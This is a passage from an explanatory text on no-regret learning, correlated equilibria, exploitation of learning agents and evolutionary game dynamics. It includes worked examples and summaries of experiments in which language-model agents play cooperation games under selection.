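The obvious rule is to follow the leader, meaning to play whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this the one-player version of fictitious play. It works very well when each round's payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, but an adversary can make it do badly. Farina (2024), in *Perspectives on learning in games*, gives a sequence that does so. Two actions earn 0 and 1/2 in the first round, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1, alternating from then on. From round 2 onwards, the leader is always the action that is about to earn nothing. The player ends with at most 1/2 in total, although either action alone would have earned about 1/2 per round. The rule can also fail without an adversary. The two fictitious players in the first section who wanted to differ but always matched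 had a regret of 1/2 per round.

No deterministic rule escapes the problem, because an adversary who can predict the player's action can make that action earn 0 and all the others 1. The player has to randomize. Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, chooses action $a$ in round $t$ with probability

$$\sigma_a^t = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)^{U_a^{t-1}/h}}{\sum_b (1+\varepsilon)^{U_b^{t-1}/h}},$$

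where $U_a^{t-1}$ is the total that $a$ would have earned so far, payoffs lie between 0 and $h$, and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. The formula is that of smooth fictitious play with the total payoff in place of the average, so the player randomizes less as one action pulls ahead. Here is a run with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $h = 1$, where an action's weight doubles each time it would have earned 1.

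| Round | Payoffs of the two actions | Weights before the round | Probabilities | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

The player expects 1.7 in total, while either action alone would have earned 2, so its regret is 0.075 per round. With $k$ actions, the expected total is always at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times that of the best fixed action, minus $(h/\varepsilon)\ln k$. A small $\varepsilon$ reduces the first loss and increases the second. Setting $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ balances them and gives

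$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^{\text{ext}}_n\right] \le 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

For a seller with 15 possible prices, the bound is about 10% of the largest possible payoff after 1,000 rounds and 1% after 100,000. The number of actions matters little, since squaring it raises the bound by a factor of only $\sqrt 2$.

All this assumes full-information feedback. A bandit learner can run the same algorithm on estimates. It divides the payoff it received by the probability of choosing that action, and enters zero for every other action. If it chose an action with probability 1/10 and earned 0.3, it enters 3, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when it enters zero. The learner also has to explore a little so that no probability gets too close to zero. The best-known algorithm of this type, Exp3, has a bound of $2.63\,h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$. With 15 prices, it needs about 26 times as many rounds as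 exponential weights for the same guarantee.

### Turning external regret into swap regret

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build a no-swap-regret learner out of $k$ copies of a no-external-regret learner, one for each action. In every round the learner does the following:

1. It asks each copy for a recommended mixture of actions.
2. It finds probabilities $\alpha$ that reproduce themselves. If it picked copy $a$ with probability $\alpha_a$ and followed that copy's recommendation, it would again play each action with the probability in $\alpha$.
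3. It draws its action from $\alpha$ and reports the round's payoffs to each copy $a$, multiplied by $\alpha_a$.

With two actions, if copy 1 assigns them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and copy 2 assigns them 0.3 and 0.7, the learner plays them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$.

Copy $a$ is in effect responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays $a$. Since it has no external regret, no fixed replacement for $a$ would have done better in those rounds than its recommendations did. The copies' recommendations combine to give what the learner played, so no set of replacements would have done better overall. With exponential weights as the copies, a careful version of the construction has a swap-regret bound of $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$, so a learner with 15 actions needs 15 times as many rounds to guarantee the same level of swap regret as of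 external regret. Newer constructions can handle far more actions, but Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) note in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the number of rounds they need grows exponentially in $1/r$, where $r$ is the accepted level of regret.

### From regret to equilibrium

Now suppose that every player in a game has external regret of at most $r$. Let $\mu$ be time-average play, so that $\mu(a)$ is the share of rounds in which the players chose the combination $a$. Grouping the rounds by combination turns the definition of external regret into

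$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \mu(a)\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - r$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$. At $r = 0$ this is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player's swap regret is at most $r$, then replacing $a_i$ with $a_i'$ only in the rounds where $i$ played $a_i$ can't gain more than $r$ either:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\; g_i(a_i \to a_i',\, a_{-i}) \le r.$$

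Here $g_i(a_i \to a_i', a_{-i})$ is player $i$'s gain in a round from switching from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others play $a_{-i}$. At $r = 0$ this inequality defines a correlated equilibrium. As regret vanishes, time-average play therefore approaches one set or the other, though it may keep moving within it.

Game theorists usually explain these equilibria with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from $\mu$ and privately tells each player its own part. In a correlated equilibrium, each player is willing to follow the recommendation after hearing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player is willing to commit to the recommendation before hearing it, if the alternative is to choose one action without hearing it. Learners' actions can become correlated without a mediator because each learner reacts to what the others did in earlier rounds.

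Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline shows that the three concepts differ using a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get −6 if they tie.

| Joint play | Average payoff to each | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each player mixes evenly and independently | −2 | Nash |
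| The six combinations without a tie, equally often | 0 | Correlated, not Nash |
| Scissors against paper and paper against scissors, equally often | 0 | Coarse correlated, not correlated |

In the second row, a player told to play paper knows that its opponent has rock or scissors with equal probability. Paper then earns 0 on average, rock −2.5 and scissors −3.5, so the player complies. In the third row, always playing rock would also earn 0, and the other fixed actions would earn less, so neither player has any external regret. But a player told to play paper knows that its opponent has scissors, and switching to rock would gain 2. This happens in half of the rounds, so the swap regret is 1 per round.

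### How much the guarantee predicts

The guarantee is most informative in two-player zero-sum games. The players' actual payoffs cancel in these games, so the sum of their external regrets equals the total they could still gain by best-responding to each other's average play. If both players use exponential weights, their average play therefore approaches equilibrium at a guaranteed rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in every such game, whereas fictitious play can be far slower. Farina describes "optimistic" versions that count the latest round's payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. If both players use one, the total they could still gain shrinks as $1/n$. Programs that minimize external regret have beaten the best human players at poker.

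Even in zero-sum games, the result concerns each player's own frequencies. The three kinds of equilibrium coincide there only in payoffs and individual frequencies, though Hartline writes that they coincide without that qualification. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, point out that ordinary rock-paper-scissors has a coarse correlated equilibrium made up entirely of ties.

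In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so two no-external-regret learners end up defecting almost always. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out exactly when the prediction is this sharp. A combination of fixed actions $a^*$ is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if there are positive weights $\gamma_i$ such that, with the gains $g_i$ defined above,

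$$\sum_i \gamma_i\, g_i(a_i \to a_i^*,\, a_{-i}) > 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a^*.$$

If the players do not always play $a^*$, the average of the left-hand side over all rounds is positive, so at least one player would have gained by playing its part of $a^*$ in every round.

Their example is a circular road with, say, three parking spots. Parking costs 10, and the fine for not paying is 25. An inspector starts at a random spot, walks round and fines only the first offender. If two drivers cheat, the better-placed one is fined a third of the time and so loses 8.33 on average, less than the 10 it costs to park. Paying is therefore not a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other driver does. But two cheats always lose 25 between them, compared with 20 if both had paid, and a lone cheat also loses 25. The condition therefore holds with equal weights, so two no-external-regret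 learners both learn to pay.

Such games are special because, if a unique coarse correlated equilibrium involves any randomizing, exactly two players randomize, over two actions each, in a game like matching pennies. In most other games, the set of coarse correlated equilibria contains many outcomes. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that it can even contain play made up only of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose A or both choose B, and each action has a duplicate that works identically but earns 0.4 less. If the players alternate in step between the two duplicates, each earns 0.6 per round. Neither has external regret, since always playing the original A would have matched only half the time and earned 0.5. Both have swap regret, since replacing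 each duplicate with its original would have earned 0.4 more in every round. Having no swap regret always rules out strictly dominated actions.

Piliouras and colleagues extend the problem to congestion games like the traffic example in the first section. They construct algorithms whose external regret vanishes at the fast rate of $1/n$ while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round. These algorithms are deliberately designed to play badly. One can, for example, follow a fixed schedule of bad actions as long as regret stays low and switch to exponential weights if it doesn't.

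Ordinary algorithms behave better than the guarantee requires. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study rules such as regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive regret so far. When regret is small, these rules play only near-best responses to the opponent's past frequencies of play, so they behave like slightly perturbed fictitious play in continuous time. In two-player games they abandon dominated actions, and they approach Nash equilibria in zero-sum and potential games. In Shapley's three-action game they may cycle, as fictitious play does. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves a related result for algorithms that favour whichever action has done best so far. If two of them converge, neither ends up using actions that are dominated given how the other plays. Knowing learners' algorithm as well as their regret therefore helps predict what they will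 do.

The guarantee also concerns averages only. Current strategies can keep cycling, or even move chaotically, while swap regret falls as $1/n$.

### What is easy to compute

A correlated equilibrium is much easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. With two players and 15 actions each, a joint distribution has 225 probabilities. A correlated equilibrium must satisfy 420 linear inequalities, and a coarse correlated equilibrium must satisfy 30. Standard linear programming software solves either system almost instantly. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices must also be independent, so each joint probability is a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer linear. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in a reasonable time, so no simple learning rule can reach one quickly in every game.

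Hartline concludes that if algorithms can't find Nash equilibria, people and markets can't either, and that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are more realistic predictions. But the hardness result concerns the worst case, and in the two-seller market from the first section, a few lines of algebra give the Nash price. Piliouras and colleagues object to the equilibria Hartline prefers, because an equilibrium can be quick to reach and still be a poor prediction, as their examples with dominated actions show.

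### Exploiting a learner

So far every player has been a learner. A more sophisticated opponent might know the learner's algorithm and plan around it. The natural benchmark for such an opponent is the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn in a single round if it committed publicly to a mixed strategy $\alpha$ and the learner best-responded:

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\ \max_{b \in BR(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b).$$

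Here $u_O$ is the opponent's payoff and $BR(\alpha)$ is the learner's set of best responses, with ties broken in the opponent's favor. $V$ is at least as high as the opponent's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the opponent can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any no-external-regret learner that has no weakly dominated actions. The opponent plays (almost) the same $\alpha$ every round, and the learner learns its best response. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that this can fail with two or more learners, because they may settle on a correlated equilibrium among themselves that is worse for the opponent.

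Against some learners, the opponent can do much better than $V$. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best action's. Exponential weights and Exp3 are mean-based. In the following game, the opponent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
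| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't earn more than 0 on average from any column. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that plays whichever action has the highest total.

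| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent earns | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The opponent earns 0.9 per round, and almost 1 if the 0.1 in the table is much smaller. Middle is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but its losses from the first half keep its total below that of Right until the very end. The learner earns 0 overall, as would the best fixed action, so it has no external regret. Its swap regret is large, because it would have earned 450 by playing Middle instead of Right. Exponential weights would switch more gradually, but over a long enough run the result is about the same.

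A no-swap-regret learner can't be exploited this way. In the Blum and Mansour construction, the copy responsible for Right is updated mainly on the rounds in which the learner plays Right. The opponent plays Bottom in those rounds, so that copy soon switches to Middle. The general proof also groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\alpha^b$ be the opponent's frequencies in the rounds where the learner plays $b$. With no swap regret, $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$, so in those rounds the opponent averages no more than it would by committing to $\alpha^b$, which is at most $V$. This holds for every $b$, so the opponent's overall average is also at most $V$.

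The protection can take a long time to take effect, because a mistake that barely lowers the learner's payoff may raise the opponent's by a lot. In one of Hartline's examples, picking the wrong action lowers the learner's payoff by only $\varepsilon$ but earns the opponent 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the opponent can earn 0.5 per round against a learner whose swap regret is 0.005 per round, even though the game's Stackelberg value is 0.

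A guarantee of no external regret is enough to protect a learner in zero-sum games, and also when the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only swap that external regret doesn't already cover is exchanging them everywhere, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. When the learner has private information, even a guarantee of no ordinary swap regret isn't enough. Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can extract the entire surplus from a buyer who bids with a mean-based algorithm, which is more than a monopolist could earn from a buyer who best-responds. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the Stackelberg benchmark to games with private information, where the learner chooses a plan for every piece of information it might receive.

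Finding the best way to exploit a mean-based learner is harder than showing that it can be exploited. An opponent can predict the learner's next action from its totals alone, so Deng and colleagues treat exploitation as the problem of choosing actions to control those totals. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for this problem was still an open question in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024).

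### Opponents who would have reacted

Both kinds of regret measure what a different action would have earned against the moves the opponents actually made, even if those opponents would have responded to the change. Suppose both players follow tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. They always cooperate, and each earns 2 per round. Against the partner's recorded cooperation, constant defection would have earned 3 per round, so each player has an external regret of 1 per round. But the partner would have retaliated, so defecting would have earned 3 once and 1 in every round after that. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* to argue that external regret penalizes a strategy for cooperating successfully.

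Policy regret replays the whole game instead. Let $U_n(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be player $i$'s expected total over $n$ rounds when the players use strategies $\pi$ that can react to the history of play. Then

$$R^{\text{pol}}_n = \max_{\pi_i'} \frac{1}{n}\left[U_n(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_n(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\right].$$

The opponents keep their strategies, but their actions may change because they see a different history. Two tit-for-tat players have almost no policy regret, since each could gain at most 1, by defecting in the last round.

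No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. An opponent might decide after the first move whether to cooperate forever or never, and a learner that makes the wrong first move can't undo it. Researchers therefore restrict the opponents, the alternatives in the comparison, or both. Versions from 2002 and 2012 assume that payoffs depend only on the last few actions, and a 2018 version for games compares the player only with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues allow alternatives that react and change over time, but they prove that the alternatives must not change too much and that all players' strategies must depend less and less on older actions. Their guarantee therefore excludes grim trigger, which responds to a single defection by defecting forever. Even with these restrictions, minimizing policy regret is computationally difficult, and one of their three algorithms relies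 on a subroutine that solves hard optimization problems.

Liu and colleagues show that when all players succeed in minimizing policy regret, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game, including more cooperative ones in the paper's experiments. But low policy regret doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Two players who always defect also have no policy regret, because no other strategy earns more against a partner who will defect whatever happens.

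## Which strategies spread when successful agents are copied?

The players in the last two sections change their own strategies. Evolutionary game theory instead studies populations in which copying makes successful strategies more common and unsuccessful ones rarer, as in the biological models of the first section. It applies equally well to companies that switch to whichever AI model earns the most for its users. Its central equation also describes some learners who change their own strategies.

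### Stability against invaders

Suppose nearly every member of a large population plays strategy $x$, a few mutants play $y$, and members meet at random in pairs. Write $f(x,y)$ for what $x$ earns against $y$. Almost everyone a mutant meets plays $x$, so its success depends mainly on how $f(y,x)$ compares with $f(x,x)$. If the two are equal, the rare meetings with mutants decide. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the resulting definition in 1973. A strategy $x$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $y$:

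1. $y$ earns no more against $x$ than $x$ itself does, so $f(y,x) \le f(x,x)$.
2. Whenever those two payoffs are equal, $y$ earns less against its own kind than $x$ earns against $y$, so $f(y,y) < f(x,y)$.

The first condition makes $x$ a best response to itself, so two players who both use it are at a Nash equilibrium. The second rules out equilibria that a mutant could enter without earning less than $x$.

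In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that costs 4, so each averages $(2-4)/2 = -1$. Two doves don't fight, and each is equally likely to get the prize. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
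| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

A hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1, and a dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1, so neither always playing hawk nor always playing dove is stable. If everyone plays hawk half the time, both actions earn 1/2, and every mutant ties with the incumbents on the first condition. The incumbent strategy earns $3/2 - 2q$ against a mutant that plays hawk with probability $q$, and the mutant earns $1 - 2q^2$ against itself. The difference is $2(q-\tfrac12)^2$, which is positive for every $q$ except 1/2, so playing hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable.

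### The replicator equation

Replicator dynamics describe how the shares of the strategies change over time. If $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$ and $A$ is the table of payoffs, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\right].$$

The term in brackets is the strategy's average payoff minus the population's average payoff. In the hawk-dove game, the share $h$ of hawks follows $\dot h = h(1-h)(1-2h)$, so between 0 and 1 it rises when below one half and falls when above. It stays at 0 or 1 if it starts there, because agents can't copy a strategy that nobody uses.

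Every Nash equilibrium of the game is a rest point of this equation, but some rest points, such as an all-dove population, are not equilibria. A rest point must be a Nash equilibrium if the population stays close to it after every small disturbance, or if the population approaches it from a starting mix that includes every strategy. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* that the population always returns to an evolutionarily stable strategy after a small enough disturbance. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2022) also define a weaker property in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, neutral stability, which allows mutants to do as well as the incumbents but no better. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors is only neutrally stable, and the population circles around it without settling.

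The results change when two separate populations play each other. If $x$ and $y$ are the shares of hawks in the two populations, then $\dot x = x(1-x)(1-2y)$ and $\dot y = y(1-y)(1-2x)$. A slight excess of hawks in one population makes dove the better action in the other, and as doves spread there, hawk becomes even better in the first. One population ends up all hawks and the other all doves. Two learners that face only each other fit this two-population case, because each adjusts its own strategy.

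### From reinforcement learning to replicator dynamics

In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that a single learner can follow the replicator equation too. They studied a rule from 1973, now known as Cross learning, in which a learner that takes an action and earns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 makes that action more likely in proportion to $r$. With step size $\alpha$, the probability $\pi_i$ of action $i$ changes by

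$$\Delta\pi_i = \begin{cases} \alpha r(1-\pi_i) & \text{if the learner chose } i,\\ -\alpha r\,\pi_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose two actions are equally likely and earn 0.8 and 0.4. Half the time the learner picks the first, whose probability rises by $0.4\alpha$. Half the time it picks the second, and the first action's probability falls by $0.2\alpha$. The average change is $0.1\alpha$. In general it is

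$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\pi_i] = \alpha\,\pi_i\Big[E_i[r] - \sum_j \pi_j E_j[r]\Big],$$

where $E_i[r]$ is the average reward from action $i$. This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. When the steps are tiny, the luck of individual rounds averages out and the learner follows the equation closely, as Bloembergen and colleagues confirmed in simulations with $\alpha = 0.001$.

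Exponential weights, the no-regret rule from the previous section, also leads to the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta U_i}$, where $U_i$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned and $\eta$ is the learning rate, differentiating with respect to time gives that equation with its right-hand side multiplied by $\eta$. Hadikhanloo and colleagues treat replicator dynamics as one case of a broad family of such rules.

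Q-learning with softmax exploration adds a term. The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much it explores. In the limit, its strategy $x$ against an opponent playing $y$ obeys

$$\dot x_i = \frac{\alpha x_i}{\tau}\left[(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\right] - \alpha x_i\Big[\ln x_i - \sum_k x_k \ln x_k\Big].$$

The first part is replicator dynamics. The second comes from the strategy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it mixes actions, and makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely. They balance where $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{(Ay)_i/\tau}$, which is the quantal response equilibrium that smooth fictitious play also reaches. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so two such learners rest at a defection rate of $1/(1+e^{-1/\tau})$, or 73% at $\tau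 = 1$ and 99% at $\tau = 0.2$.

These limits assume that the steps are very small and that the learners do not condition on past play. The Q-learning equation also assumes that every action's value updates at the same rate. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action it chose, so its path can differ from the equation's. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this by dividing each step by the probability of the chosen action. The pricing algorithms of Calvano and colleagues meet none of these assumptions, since they update one value at a time, move it 15% of the way to its new estimate, and respond to last round's prices.

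The approximation also holds only for a limited time. With a fixed step and rewards that are always positive, a Cross learner eventually settles on one action by chance, even in matching pennies, where play under the replicator equation would cycle forever.

### Why cooperation is hard to keep stable

In repeated games, evolutionary stability is too strict a requirement. Suppose a population plays tit-for-tat in the same prisoner's dilemma, repeated with a discount factor of 0.9. A mutant that always cooperates earns 2 per round against everyone, just as tit-for-tat does, so selection does not remove it and its share can grow by chance. A constant defector averages 1.2 against tit-for-tat but 3 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population, defectors spread because they earn more than the 2 that everyone else gets.

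Any strategy includes instructions for situations that never arise while everyone follows it, such as what to do after a defection. A mutant that differs only in those instructions plays identically, so it ties on both conditions for evolutionary stability. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable if the future matters enough. Occasional mistakes can change this, because they make the unused instructions matter. In 2012 Matthijs van Veelen, Julián García and colleagues simulated evolution in this game with an unlimited supply of possible mutants. Cooperation repeatedly arose and collapsed, and defection was more common.

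The same researchers found that cooperation became common when players met their own kind slightly more often than chance. To see why, suppose that with probability $r$ a player meets a copy of itself, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a share $c$ of cooperators, a cooperator averages $2r + (1-r)\,2c$ and a defector $r + (1-r)(1+2c)$. The difference is $2r-1$, so cooperation spreads when $r$ is above 1/2, whatever its current share. More generally, if cooperating costs the player $k$ and gives its partner $b$, the condition is

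$$r\,b > k.$$

Biologists know this as Hamilton's rule, with $r$ as the relatedness of two animals. When the game is repeated, cooperation can spread at a much lower $r$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a few tit-for-tat players among constant defectors average $2r + 0.9(1-r)$ while the defectors get about 1, so tit-for-tat spreads if $r$ exceeds 1/11.

A popular AI model will often meet copies of itself, but popularity alone gives it no advantage over rival models, because they meet those copies just as often. To gain one, the model has to meet its copies more often than its rivals do, which could happen if, for example, a marketplace paired agents from the same vendor.

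### What gets copied in AI populations

Copying can happen when users choose a vendor's model, often after hearing how it worked for others, or when they reuse and edit prompts. Developers also copy networks during training. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, they train many networks in parallel and periodically replace the weights and settings of weak ones with those of stronger ones, making small changes to the settings.

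When users switch between frozen models, the models' shares change but their behaviour does not. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that when every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma was larger, a standard model of imitation produced a larger share of constant defectors, but the five language models tested behaved like constant defectors less often.

Agents may also copy without regard to success. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes AI agents that had found a public wiki and used it to help each other with a test. The agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how often each option appeared in what they could see. Visible pages with few contributors attracted nearly as many newcomers as equally visible pages with many. Replicator dynamics would be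 a poor model of this population, because an option's spread depended on its visibility rather than its payoff.

### Selection among written strategies

Most of the experiments so far impose copying by payoff. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 strategies that were supposed to be aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. An agent had one of these three attitudes and drew a matching strategy at random for each opponent. The attitudes then competed in a Moran process, a model of selection in small populations:

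1. Each of the 12 agents plays every other agent.
2. The simulation picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random.
3. These steps repeat until all 12 have the same attitude.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended all-aggressive under the standard prompt. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

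| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| *No selection at all* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

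Aggression did worse than chance in every condition, though only slightly for ChatGPT-4o when aggressive agents started in the majority. The payoffs explain why the gap was so small there. Aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategies averaged 1.81 against each other, while cooperative and neutral ones averaged 1.55 against them, so aggression was evolutionarily stable. In a large population that was two-thirds aggressive, cooperative agents would still have earned more, at 2.03 against 1.93. But agents don't play themselves, so in a population of 12, an aggressive agent met seven other aggressive agents and a cooperative one met eight. Both then averaged 1.94, so neither had an advantage and chance decided which spread.

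Noise mostly weakened selection by making payoffs more similar, so the high figures in the last column are not evidence that aggression earned higher payoffs. Across all the prompts tested, only the two Gemini models exceeded 67%, and the highest figure was 77%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These runs also show the neutral drift described above. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other about 99% of the time, and each attitude took over in 49% of the balanced runs. But the Moran process here had no mutation, so defectors could not return after this drift, and the experiments can't show whether cooperation would have lasted if they had.

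In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose each move themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and ten classic strategies started with two copies each, and those that scored better gained copies over five phases. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini cooperated on 2% of its moves and made up 16 of the 24 agents at the end. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and here it was 25%.

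When that chance was 90%, GPT-4o mini grew to three copies and Gemini stayed at two. At 75%, no strategy gained or lost a copy, partly because rounding meant that a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to earn a third. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

### Selection in larger groups

With more than two players, it is harder to punish a defector without hurting everyone else. In their 2026 study, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to write either a selfish or a collective strategy. After playing, each user $i$ compared payoffs with a random peer $j$ and copied the peer's choices with probability

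$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}.$$

Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap led to copying only 73% of the time. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double and everyone shares them | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
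| Collective risk: half the group must contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool: a shared stock regrows if players hold back | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, users of selfish GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help collective users because some groups consist entirely of them by luck and do very well. However, playing more games per generation should average out this luck, and the number of games hardly changed the results. Two other differences may matter more: a contributor to the public good gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64, and one player's behaviour has more influence on three others than on 63.

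The agents in this simulation could not communicate with each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examined communication in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It put the payoffs from matches between language models into the replicator equation for three personas, and found that communication shifted the population towards the benevolent persona.

The size of the whole population matters separately from the size of the groups. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five deployed models play a game in which six players must together contribute 120 units over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. The researchers then calculated which model would prevail if agents imitated those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3-235B prevailed, and it tended to stop contributing in the last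 round. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups met the target 47% of the time under this imitation process, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random.

Within one group, an agent that contributes less than the others always earns more than they do, even if it ruins the group and itself. In a population of 30, a Qwen agent also competed with members of groups it had not ruined. At moderate and high risk, selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share. This result depended on fairly strong selection and on which models were available.

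### Selection among prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to prompts in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know how they earned money. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each token of output, it fell from 37% to 10%, because shorter answers left out the working. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all the surviving prompts descended from a single original.

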